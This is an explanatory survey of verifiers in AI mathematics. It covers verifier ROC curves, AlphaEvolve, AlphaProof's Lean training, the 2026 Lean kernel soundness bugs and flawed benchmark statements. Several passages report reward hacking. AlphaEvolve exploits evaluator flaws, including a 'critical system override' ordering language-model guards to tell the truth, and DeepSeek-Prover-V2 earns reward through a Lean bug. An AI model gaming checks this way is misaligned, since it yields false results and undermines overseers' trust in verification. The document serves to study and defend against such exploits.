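Many verifiers return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for a pass. A higher threshold lowers a, the pass rate of wrong attempts, but raises b, the rejection rate of right ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the pass rate of right attempts, 1 − b, against a for every threshold.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for any one question, p and this curve completely determine how accurate the selected answers are. They studied two methods. Rejection sampling draws attempts until one scores above a threshold, while best-of-N draws a fixed number and submits the one with the highest score. As the computing budget grows, both approach the same accuracy:

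limit = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

Here m is the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point, where a is zero. The formula is the earlier one with (1 − b)/a replaced by the value it approaches at the strictest thresholds. If p is 0.1, a slope of 10 gives a limit of 53% and a slope of 100 gives 92%. Accuracy can reach 100% only if some right attempts score higher than every wrong one.

The rest of the curve matters only for small searches. With two attempts, the gain from best-of-N depends on the area under the whole curve, a common summary of a verifier's quality. When there are many attempts, the selected answers come from the very top of the score range, so the gain depends on how often wrong answers score that high. A verifier with a large area under the curve can therefore still be a poor choice for a long search.

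A small trial therefore also can't predict how accurate a large search will be. Dorner and colleagues tested this using Qwen3 and Llama models to write and score answers. On one school mathematics question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy for up to three attempts, but the results diverged with more. Over a full test set of such questions, a 4-billion-parameter judge did as well as a 32-billion-parameter one at small budgets but worse at larger ones. For individual questions, the researchers estimated the curve from 1,000 answers and used it to predict the accuracy of both methods closely.

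The limit may apply to training too. Dorner and colleagues show that with a pass/fail reward, as the penalty for moving away from the original model approaches zero, the optimal policy reproduces the original model's passing attempts in their original proportions. Actual training can produce a worse policy, because Egashira and colleagues found that the false-acceptance rate can rise as the policy changes.

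### Evolutionary search against a numerical score

In best-of-N selection, each attempt is independent, so one false acceptance doesn't make another more likely. In evolutionary search, new attempts are variations on the highest-scoring earlier ones. If one attempt scores highly by exploiting a fault in the evaluator, many later attempts can exploit the same fault, even though nobody is training the model.

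AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, works this way. It keeps a population of computer programs, and in each round a language model rewrites some of the best. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs the new programs and scores them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). In most of them, the goal was to find an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. The programs were usually search procedures. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to the language model could lead to millions of quick trials.

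The system slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It also exploited flaws in several evaluators, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Their first problem concerned how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically, and the search always produced highly irregular functions for which the estimates were wrong and the scores impossibly high. The team says it would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed size, which worked well on related problems. The integrals of such functions are finite sums, so a program can calculate them without this approximation.

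Another exploit involved rounding. In the blog post *math discovery at scale*, Tao (2025) describes a search for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point, so the evaluator could not tell the distances apart. Tao's remedies are exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which tracks the range in which each true value must lie.

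A checker can safely tolerate a small error if a proof shows that an exact solution still exists. The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The team's evaluator added up the overlaps, but rounding often kept the total from reaching exactly zero. They accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰ because they could prove that an exact arrangement exists when the total is that small. With this tolerance, they raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 spheres to 593.

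The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A checker that looked only at recorded positions could accept a shape that cut through the wall between them. The team therefore counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. This method underestimates good shapes. In a three-dimensional version, the best new shape had a guaranteed volume of 1.81, while the team estimated its true volume at 1.84. Even the guaranteed volume was larger than those of the two earlier candidates, which were about 1.74 and 1.77.

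Exploits were harder to remove when language models were part of the evaluator. In one logic puzzle, a program had to find a $110 prize by questioning three guards, played by cheap language models, some of whom might lie. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but the evaluator underrated it. It earned only $83 on average because the models could not reliably follow its convoluted questions. As the search continued, the questions became less and less like the puzzle. The winning version scored the full $110 by announcing a "critical system override" and ordering the guard to tell the truth.

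An evaluator can also be accurate but test too little, which leaves a specification gap. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team asked for a program that handles a grid of any size n, but scored it only on perfect squares such as 25 and 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square. The team tested one of them on other sizes and got inconsistent results.

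Strict pass/fail scoring would prevent some exploits, but it gives the search little guidance. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of how many touched. A practical compromise is to search with a graded score and apply an exact check to the final result. For one construction in finite geometry, the team used Google DeepMind's Deep Think to write a proof and its AlphaProof system to translate it into Lean. A similar construction in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

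Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that AlphaEvolve had since helped to solve several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers. A Ramsey number is the smallest size at which a network must contain one of two given patterns. A single network that avoids both patterns establishes a lower bound, and a program can confirm this by checking every group of points, with no rounding or tolerance to exploit. Showing that no larger network avoids both patterns takes a proof rather than an example.

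## How a proof checker works and how models learn from it

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, or too many for any computer to try, so they need a proof. A proof assistant checks that proof with a finite computation. It makes errors so rarely that a model can spend days searching for a proof, or train on millions of problems, with little risk of learning from an invalid proof that passed the check.

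### From statement to checked proof

In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of words", and the software rejects a program that uses a value of the wrong type. Lean treats mathematical statements as types and their proofs as values of those types, called terms. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair of proofs, one of P and one of Q. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the right type.

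Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for finding Lean proofs. One of their examples is the theorem that if P and Q hold, then Q and P hold. With one step per line, a proof looks like this:

```
theorem swap_and (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
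  · exact h.1
```

The first line states the theorem. P and Q are arbitrary statements, h is an assumed proof of "P and Q", and the goal is to prove Q ∧ P. The remaining lines are tactics, small programs that build the proof step by step. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two, first Q and then P. The second half of h proves Q, and the first half proves P.

The tactics together produce the term ⟨h.2, h.1⟩, which Lean passes to the kernel. The kernel works out the term's type from fixed rules. h has type P ∧ Q, so h.2 has type Q and h.1 has type P, and the pair has type Q ∧ P. That matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. The kernel would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because its type is P ∧ Q.

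An unfinished proof can still compile. If `sorry` replaced the last step, Lean would accept the file with a warning, because `sorry` can stand in for any missing proof. It relies on an axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof) called `sorryAx`. Users can also add their own axioms, including the theorem they are supposed to prove, so a pass means little until someone has checked which axioms the proof uses. The command `#print axioms swap_and` lists them, and for this example the list is empty. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another allows an element to be chosen from any non-empty type, and the third makes related objects equal in a construction called a quotient.

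Searching the file for the word "sorry" does not catch every incomplete proof. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found that an open model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, wrote proofs that compiled and did not contain the word but still depended on `sorryAx`. The model made 128 attempts at each of 659 university competition problems, and an audit of the axioms removed eight of its apparent successes. AlphaProof's search uses a private axiom that could prove any statement, as a shortcut for switching a goal to its negation. This is harmless because Lean checks each finished proof again and a further command confirms that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

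The kernel checks the finished term however it was produced, so nobody has to trust the tactics, the search program or the model. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it can't make a bad proof pass. The kernel also has few rules. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) sets out Lean's core language with just six kinds of expression. A proof can therefore run to millions of lines that no one will read, while the code that has to be right stays small enough for people to study and rewrite. Carneiro wrote a second checker in Lean itself, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 checkers in a public comparison. Kernels occasionally have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend running several checkers on the same proof.

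Rocq uses a type theory similar to Lean's and also has a kernel that checks terms. According to Carneiro, Lean's designers wanted simpler primitives partly because interacting features in Rocq's kernel had periodically caused it to accept false proofs. Isabelle instead treats a theorem as a protected kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create, and each function applies one rule of logic. Isabelle can therefore check each step as it happens, without storing a complete proof term. Most of its users work in a simpler logic than Lean's, one in which types cannot depend on values.

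### What a failed search means

When a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A rejection shows only that the attempt was not a proof, so the statement may be false, or it may be true with a proof that the search did not find. Some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms.

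Even a long run of failed proof attempts is weak evidence that a statement is false. If the statement is true and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of proving it, there is a 99.9% chance that a thousand attempts will all fail. Under GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

One remedy is to try to prove the negation as well, since a proof of the negation shows that the statement is false. AlphaProof did this at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Google's Gemini model proposed 500 candidate answers to each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest, so failing to refute an answer does not show that it is correct.

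A single counterexample disproves a claim about every number. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Models can learn to find such counterexamples from a checker's feedback. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) removed one assumption at a time from undergraduate theorems and kept 4,707 statements that became false. Each statement has its own Python program that checks proposed counterexamples.

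Researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate 1,000 correct counterexamples. Every training statement was false, and the model learned to produce a supposed counterexample to any statement. The share of 347 true theorems that it recognized as true fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning on the checker's verdicts raised that share to 65% and the success rate on false statements from 35% to 50%. When the reward also gave partial credit, such as for examples that met the remaining assumptions, the success rate on false statements was the same, but the model recognized only 34% of the true theorems.

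Another remedy is to split the theorem into lemmas, which are smaller theorems that the main proof uses. Each lemma that passes the checker is a definite gain, even if the whole theorem remains unproved. However, a proposed lemma can be false, or true but useless.

### AlphaProof's training loop

AlphaProof's policy is a network with 3 billion parameters. It reads the current state of a proof (what is known and what remains to be shown), suggests tactics, and estimates how many more are needed to finish the proof. Google DeepMind first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 examples of tactics from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

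AlphaProof's reinforcement learning needed far more formal problems than people had written. A version of Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. On 50 representative IMO problems, its translation was right 60% of the time. Wrong translations mattered little at this stage because the aim was to get better at proving, and AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

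A program called the matchmaker picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it. It favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and it allows a longer search after failures. The search then grows a tree in which each node is a proof state and each branch a tactic. Lean runs every suggested tactic, and the search discards those that fail. At a state s, it follows the tactic a with the highest value of

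Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(a | s)^(1/τ) × √(visits to all tactics at s) / (visits to a + 1)

The first term, Q, favours tactics that seem to bring the proof close to completion. It equals γ^(k − 1), where k is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a discount factor. The second term favours tactics that the search has rarely tried but to which the network assigns a high probability, π(a | s). τ controls how much these probabilities affect the choice, and the weight c(s) grows slowly as the search returns to s.

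Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. If one part needs three more tactics and the other seven, the score including the split is −8, compared with −11 if both parts counted. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty.

When the search succeeds, its proof or disproof becomes training data. The network learns to suggest the tactics that worked and to predict how many steps remained. This method leaves out failed attempts, whereas GRPO trains the model to make them less likely. One-tenth of each training batch still comes from Mathlib. The whole phase took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and translating the problems took about 100,000 more.

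For the hardest problems, AlphaProof runs the same training loop again on the problem and variants of it. Gemini writes the variants, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and then writes variants of the promising ones, up to hundreds of thousands in all. AlphaProof can prove some of the easier variants before it can prove the original problem, and what the network learns from those proofs may help it solve the original. The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing.

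| Average computing per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past IMO problems | University competition (Putnam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after two to three days of such training on each, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Experts had translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also AlphaProof's weakest subject on past IMO problems, at 20.3% compared with over 70% in algebra and number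 theory.

### Whole proofs and teams of agents

Many other systems write a complete proof in one go, often after reasoning in ordinary language, and submit it to Lean. This fits the standard RLVR loop, with one verdict per attempt and no search tree. A single wrong line fails the whole attempt, however good the rest is. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which works this way, had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems in the table. Comparing it with AlphaProof doesn't isolate the effect of search, because AlphaProof also had a much larger training effort.

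To isolate the effect of search, Vamshi and Yang used one small model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, in two ways. With 32 whole-proof attempts per problem, it solved 18 of the 659 Putnam problems. It solved 26 when the 32 attempts were spread over a tree of subgoals written in ordinary language, with Lean's results guiding the choice of branch. With 128 attempts, it solved 22 problems using whole-proof attempts and 36 using the tree search. The tree search also used extra model calls to propose and grade subgoals, so the two methods did not necessarily use the same amount of computation for the same number of attempts.

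The strongest systems of 2026 work on a larger scale. In early September, Axiom Math's prover led Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, with 264 solved. Axiom has since announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog. General-purpose models have also become strong provers, especially when many copies divide the work.

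### Fermat's Last Theorem and new results

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof that a team of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The work took about six billion output tokens from a general-purpose research model, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

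The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. The platform breaks a large theorem into small pieces that agents can prove in parallel (DAPLab, *Prove2Me*, 2026). Once Lean accepts a piece, other agents can rely on it without rereading its proof.

Under this division of labour, agents could spend days trying to prove a false lemma. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning about a class of functions, and the second agent dropped its planned approach. The kernel could not have caught this error at that stage, because it checks only finished proofs.

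The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, over five times the size of Mathlib. It contains no `sorry` and uses only the three standard axioms. Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize a more modern proof, compiled it and ran an independent check. He reports in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores. Smaller projects no longer need such resources. Anthropic researchers used three consumer subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a classic result of number theory, in three days.

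Machine-checked proofs now accompany new results as well as theorems that mathematicians already believed, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof that an AI had written. In October it released 722 mathematics papers, nearly half of which came with some Lean code, though not always for the main theorem.

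In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Breitner recounts that people rushed to check it with con-leche, a checker he had just created, which comes with a proof of its own correctness. For a new theorem like this, Lean can determine whether the proof is valid before mathematicians have had time to understand it.

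### What the checker leaves unrewarded

The kernel accepts any valid proof, whether or not people can read it. Hales describes a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that an AI wrote in about 500,000 lines. It was later pruned to about 200,000, and both versions pass. AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic encourages shorter proofs, but a short proof can still be obscure, for example when one powerful tactic hides the idea that makes the argument work. Anthropic says its Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

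A valid proof may also add no insight. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, and he writes that mathematically the formalization "tells us essentially nothing". It does show what AI can now formalize. He is continuing his own project because he promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide through the modern proof for human readers. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses AI-written Lean to check quickly that a theorem is correct, but thinks that formalizing the theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it.

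The kernel also cannot check whether a definition is useful, yet later work has to build on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

The reward also doesn't cover the choice of what to prove. AlphaProof's matchmaker ranks problems by "interestingness", which only measures whether a problem is new to the system or moderately difficult for it. A dull identity that AlphaProof proves half the time ranks above a deep conjecture that it never proves. Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste and the invention of new concepts as open research questions.

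## When the proof-checking software is wrong

In the summer of 2026, several people got Lean to accept false theorems, usually with an AI model's help. Errors like these can enter at four layers: the harness, which sends a policy's attempts to Lean and turns the response into a reward; Lean's front end, which converts the text of a proof into a term; the compiled code that some proofs rely on, which Lean runs outside the kernel; and the kernel itself.

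### Faults outside the kernel

Harness faults can be simple. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) warn that the problem file, or any file it imports, may already contain an axiom that states the theorem. Some harnesses only compile the proof and search it for the word `sorry`, which leaves them vulnerable to mistakes in the front end.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited one of these mistakes. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a tactic could report success while leaving a step unproved, without the usual warning. DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded proofs Lean accepted, so a proof that relied on this bug could earn the same reward as a real one. The model's technical report, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), already described the exploit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs among those DeepSeek claimed.

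Vamshi and Yang removed eight of the model's apparent successes on the Putnam problems after an audit, which also covered a shorter run and their tree search. When a discarded proof contained a construction known from the exploit, they deleted the construction and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
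| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

With plain sampling, increasing the attempts from 32 to 128 added five apparent solutions but only one real one. The exploit may still have been rare. The longer run made 84,352 attempts, so if each of the eight false solutions passed only once, the exploit worked about once in 10,500 attempts. It accounted for 44% of the apparent solutions because the model could solve so few problems correctly.

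Vamshi and Yang do not blame the tree search for the larger numbers in the lower rows. At 128 attempts, the audit removed nearly the same share of each method's solutions, since the search found more genuine solutions as well as more false ones. Two other provers went through the same audit, and none of their proofs depended on `sorryAx`. DeepSeek's model also had no false successes on two physics benchmarks. Vamshi and Yang suspect that it didn't know enough formal physics to write the surrounding code that the exploit needs.

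Lean's kernel is slow at long calculations, so Lean offers a tactic, `native_decide`, that compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the result through an extra axiom. This is a risk because the proof then depends on the whole compiler. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, known compiler bugs have led to proofs of False, Lean's built-in contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

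A mistake outside the kernel can also mislead someone watching the screen. Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a proved theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference, these mean that the kernel has accepted a proof from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the marks beside a nonsensical proof. The security company found the fault, which was in a low-level function that extracts substrings, while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method. The kernel was sound in this respect. Lean's developers have since fixed a mismatch between the function's logical definition and its running code.

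### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

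The file used a bug in Lean's kernel that made any theorem provable, and it contained no discovery about the conjecture. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described the events in a postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers posted a fix one hour later.

The bug affected types that refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the definition had an unused parameter, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel did not check the expression the user had supplied for it, so an invalid expression could go undetected. The front end checks these expressions, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, but a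 program that sends definitions directly to the kernel could. De Moura describes this as an implementation mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

Nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the file was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let this expression through. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and a newer version fixed it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner hypothesizes that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

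If two checkers made random, independent errors, a false proof would rarely get past both. A search aimed at both checkers can get a false proof past them much more often, because one file can exploit a different bug in each. When a model is trained on both checkers' verdicts, adding the second checker therefore gives less protection than the two error rates would suggest.

Human readers were a further safeguard in this case. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Kumar published the file as a playful part of his company's launch, and anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the cheat. The post also offers a bet that within a year, a false proof of this kind will get past review by both people and AI.

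### More kernel bugs in 2026

The Collatz bug was one of eight soundness bugs (bugs that let a false theorem through) that Lean's developers fixed between July 22 and August 21. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to fake a proof. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the Collatz bug and three more.

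OpenAI's internal models found the last three, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported them. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes each:

- The kernel stored earlier results about which expressions were equal and combined them incorrectly, so its answer could depend on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits, and nanoda caught both.
- The kernel misjudged whether certain expressions were propositions. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The developers believe that Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, does not have this bug.
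- A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory on a machine with at least 18 GB free. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime software were safe.

All three need deliberately constructed input. *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) explains that they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for people who check only their own work. A model in training counts as an untrusted source because it is rewarded for anything that passes.

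None of these release notes reports an accepted theorem that failed after the fixes. In late November, a repaired version of the official kernel accepted all of Mathlib in Lean Kernel Arena's public tests. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October papers used a version of Lean released after the fixes.

### Defences

The easiest defence is to allow only the three standard axioms. This catches missing steps, added axioms and reliance on compiled code, but not a kernel bug, since a proof that exploits one may use no axioms at all.

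Another defence is to check the finished proof in a separate process, so that the prover's code can't interfere with the kernel. Lean users discussed this well before the bugs of 2026. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), one contributor suggested a small program that would load finished files and recheck every declaration with the kernel, without running any of the author's code. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute asked for a tool that people could safely use on AI-generated proofs and proofs submitted for prize money.

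Lean's developers now recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. It allows only a restricted set of axioms and rules out `native_decide`. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, but the Collatz bug did, as Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports. Of the five soundness bugs on the list for version 4.33.0, two could fool comparator when it ran without an external checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator does not solve every problem and cite the front-end bug that DeepSeek's model exploited. Vamshi and Yang's list of axioms did expose that bug, however.

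Developers disagree about what to do next. De Moura argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz file needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. His organization has promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing. The later bugs partly support him, since Nanoda stopped two of the three that OpenAI found and another checker probably stopped the third. But separate programs are not always independent. Lean4Lean also had the official kernel's Collatz bug, because Carneiro had copied that part of the kernel's design.

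Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discusses kernel size in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* and acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. The argument for a smaller kernel is that each feature inside it is another place where a mistake can let a false theorem through. Lean's kernel generates auxiliary types itself. In Isabelle's most widely used logic, code outside the kernel builds such types from simpler ones and has to prove their properties, so a mistake there normally leads to a failed proof instead of a false theorem. In systems that store whole proofs, this design makes the proofs longer because more of the reasoning is spelled out. A smaller logic would also not have prevented the memory bug, which was in the runtime. The two remedies are compatible, since a small kernel is easier to write a second time.

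Lean Kernel Arena makes it easier to compare checkers. Its public suite contains 97 invalid proofs, including one based on the Collatz bug (the test "nested-unused-param"). In November, 15 of the 36 entries, including the official kernel, rejected all 97. Some of the others declined tests that used features they do not support. A perfect score shows that a checker has none of the known bugs, but it may have others in places nobody has looked. Carneiro argues that testing in general has this limit, because soundness bugs usually occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong.

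A mathematical proof that the kernel is correct could cover those cases too. Carneiro wrote his checker in Lean partly so that people could prove theorems about it. It can check all of Mathlib, though Carneiro reports that it takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. The proof of its correctness is unfinished. Kang and Kim explain that accepting one false proof would show that a kernel is unsound, but only a mathematical proof could establish that it accepts nothing invalid, because that claim covers every possible input. They add that the current official kernel has no such proof. Even a verified kernel would leave open whether Lean's logic is consistent, because a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

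### How the kernel compares with other verifiers

The kernel makes far fewer false acceptances than most other verifiers when nobody has designed the proofs to exploit its bugs. The best-documented bugs of 2026 needed carefully constructed input, and the people or models that found them were looking for them. By contrast, a language model checking ordinary answers to MATH-500 problems passed a third of the wrong ones, and HumanEval's original tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for the kernel, and such a rate would be little help in predicting how often it would accept false proofs from a policy that is searching for a bug.

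The front end and the harness deserve less confidence than the kernel. In Vamshi and Yang's longer plain run, nearly half of the apparent solutions were false, even though the kernel worked correctly. A report that "Lean accepted the proof" is therefore hard to interpret unless you know which version of Lean ran, which axioms the proof used and whether a separate process checked it.

Kernel errors are also easier to repair than most errors. Once someone finds a false proof, experts can agree that it is wrong, fix the missing check and recheck every stored proof. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck Mathlib, and the fastest independent checker takes about one minute. At that speed, a training system could send every accepted proof to a second kernel before giving the reward. It could also reserve a third kernel for audits, so that training never rewards the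 policy for exploiting that kernel's errors.

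## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a kernel with no bugs checks a proof only against the statement it receives. Here is Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n > 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In a post for the Xena Project, Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that omits the condition that a, b and c in aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ are positive. It looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

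A false statement has no valid proof, so people would probably notice this mistake when provers kept failing or one of them found the counterexample. The main specification gap in formal proof is a statement weaker than the intended theorem. It is more dangerous than a false statement because people can mistake a proof of it for a proof of the theorem.

### Common traps

A Lean function has to return a value for every input of the right type, so operations such as division need a conventional result where ordinary mathematics has none. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. Dividing by zero or taking the real square root of a negative number also gives zero. These conventions are consistent, and they save people from proving that a denominator isn't zero each time they write a fraction.

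A proof assistant's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, so the rule a − b + b = a fails when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side is 3. The rule x / x = 1 fails when x is 0. A convention can also make a false claim true. In Lean, the equation 1 / x = 0 has a solution, x = 0.

Missing hypotheses are another common fault, though telling whether one matters can take some mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version drops the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional. They call the assumption essential, but the result holds in any dimension given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms.

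Contradictory hypotheses are the most damaging, because any conclusion follows from them. An early version of a problem in the benchmark CombiBench was meant to assume that N was the smallest period of a sequence, so it required that no smaller number be a period. But 0 counts as a period, since shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No positive N could meet the requirement, so a model could prove the conclusion without doing any combinatorics.

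In training, a false statement only wastes computing time, since every attempt to prove it fails. But if a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, the policy can earn the reward by finding the contradiction, and it may then look for contradictions in other statements.

Some weak formal statements have been mistaken for open problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of Erdős's Problem 124 on its own. That version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

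### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five sets of problems that researchers use to test Lean provers, to find out how common such faults are. They wrote programs that search each statement for risky patterns, such as a division with no condition on the denominator. When a program finds one, it tries to prove that the risk cannot arise, for example that the denominator is never zero, and reports the pattern only if it cannot. Other programs look for values that disprove the theorem, for hypotheses that cannot all be true, and for axioms that a prover could simply cite.

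The programs produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 are certified defects, which means that a machine can confirm the fault. Added up by benchmark, the results are:

| Benchmark | Versions audited | Problems across all versions | Findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
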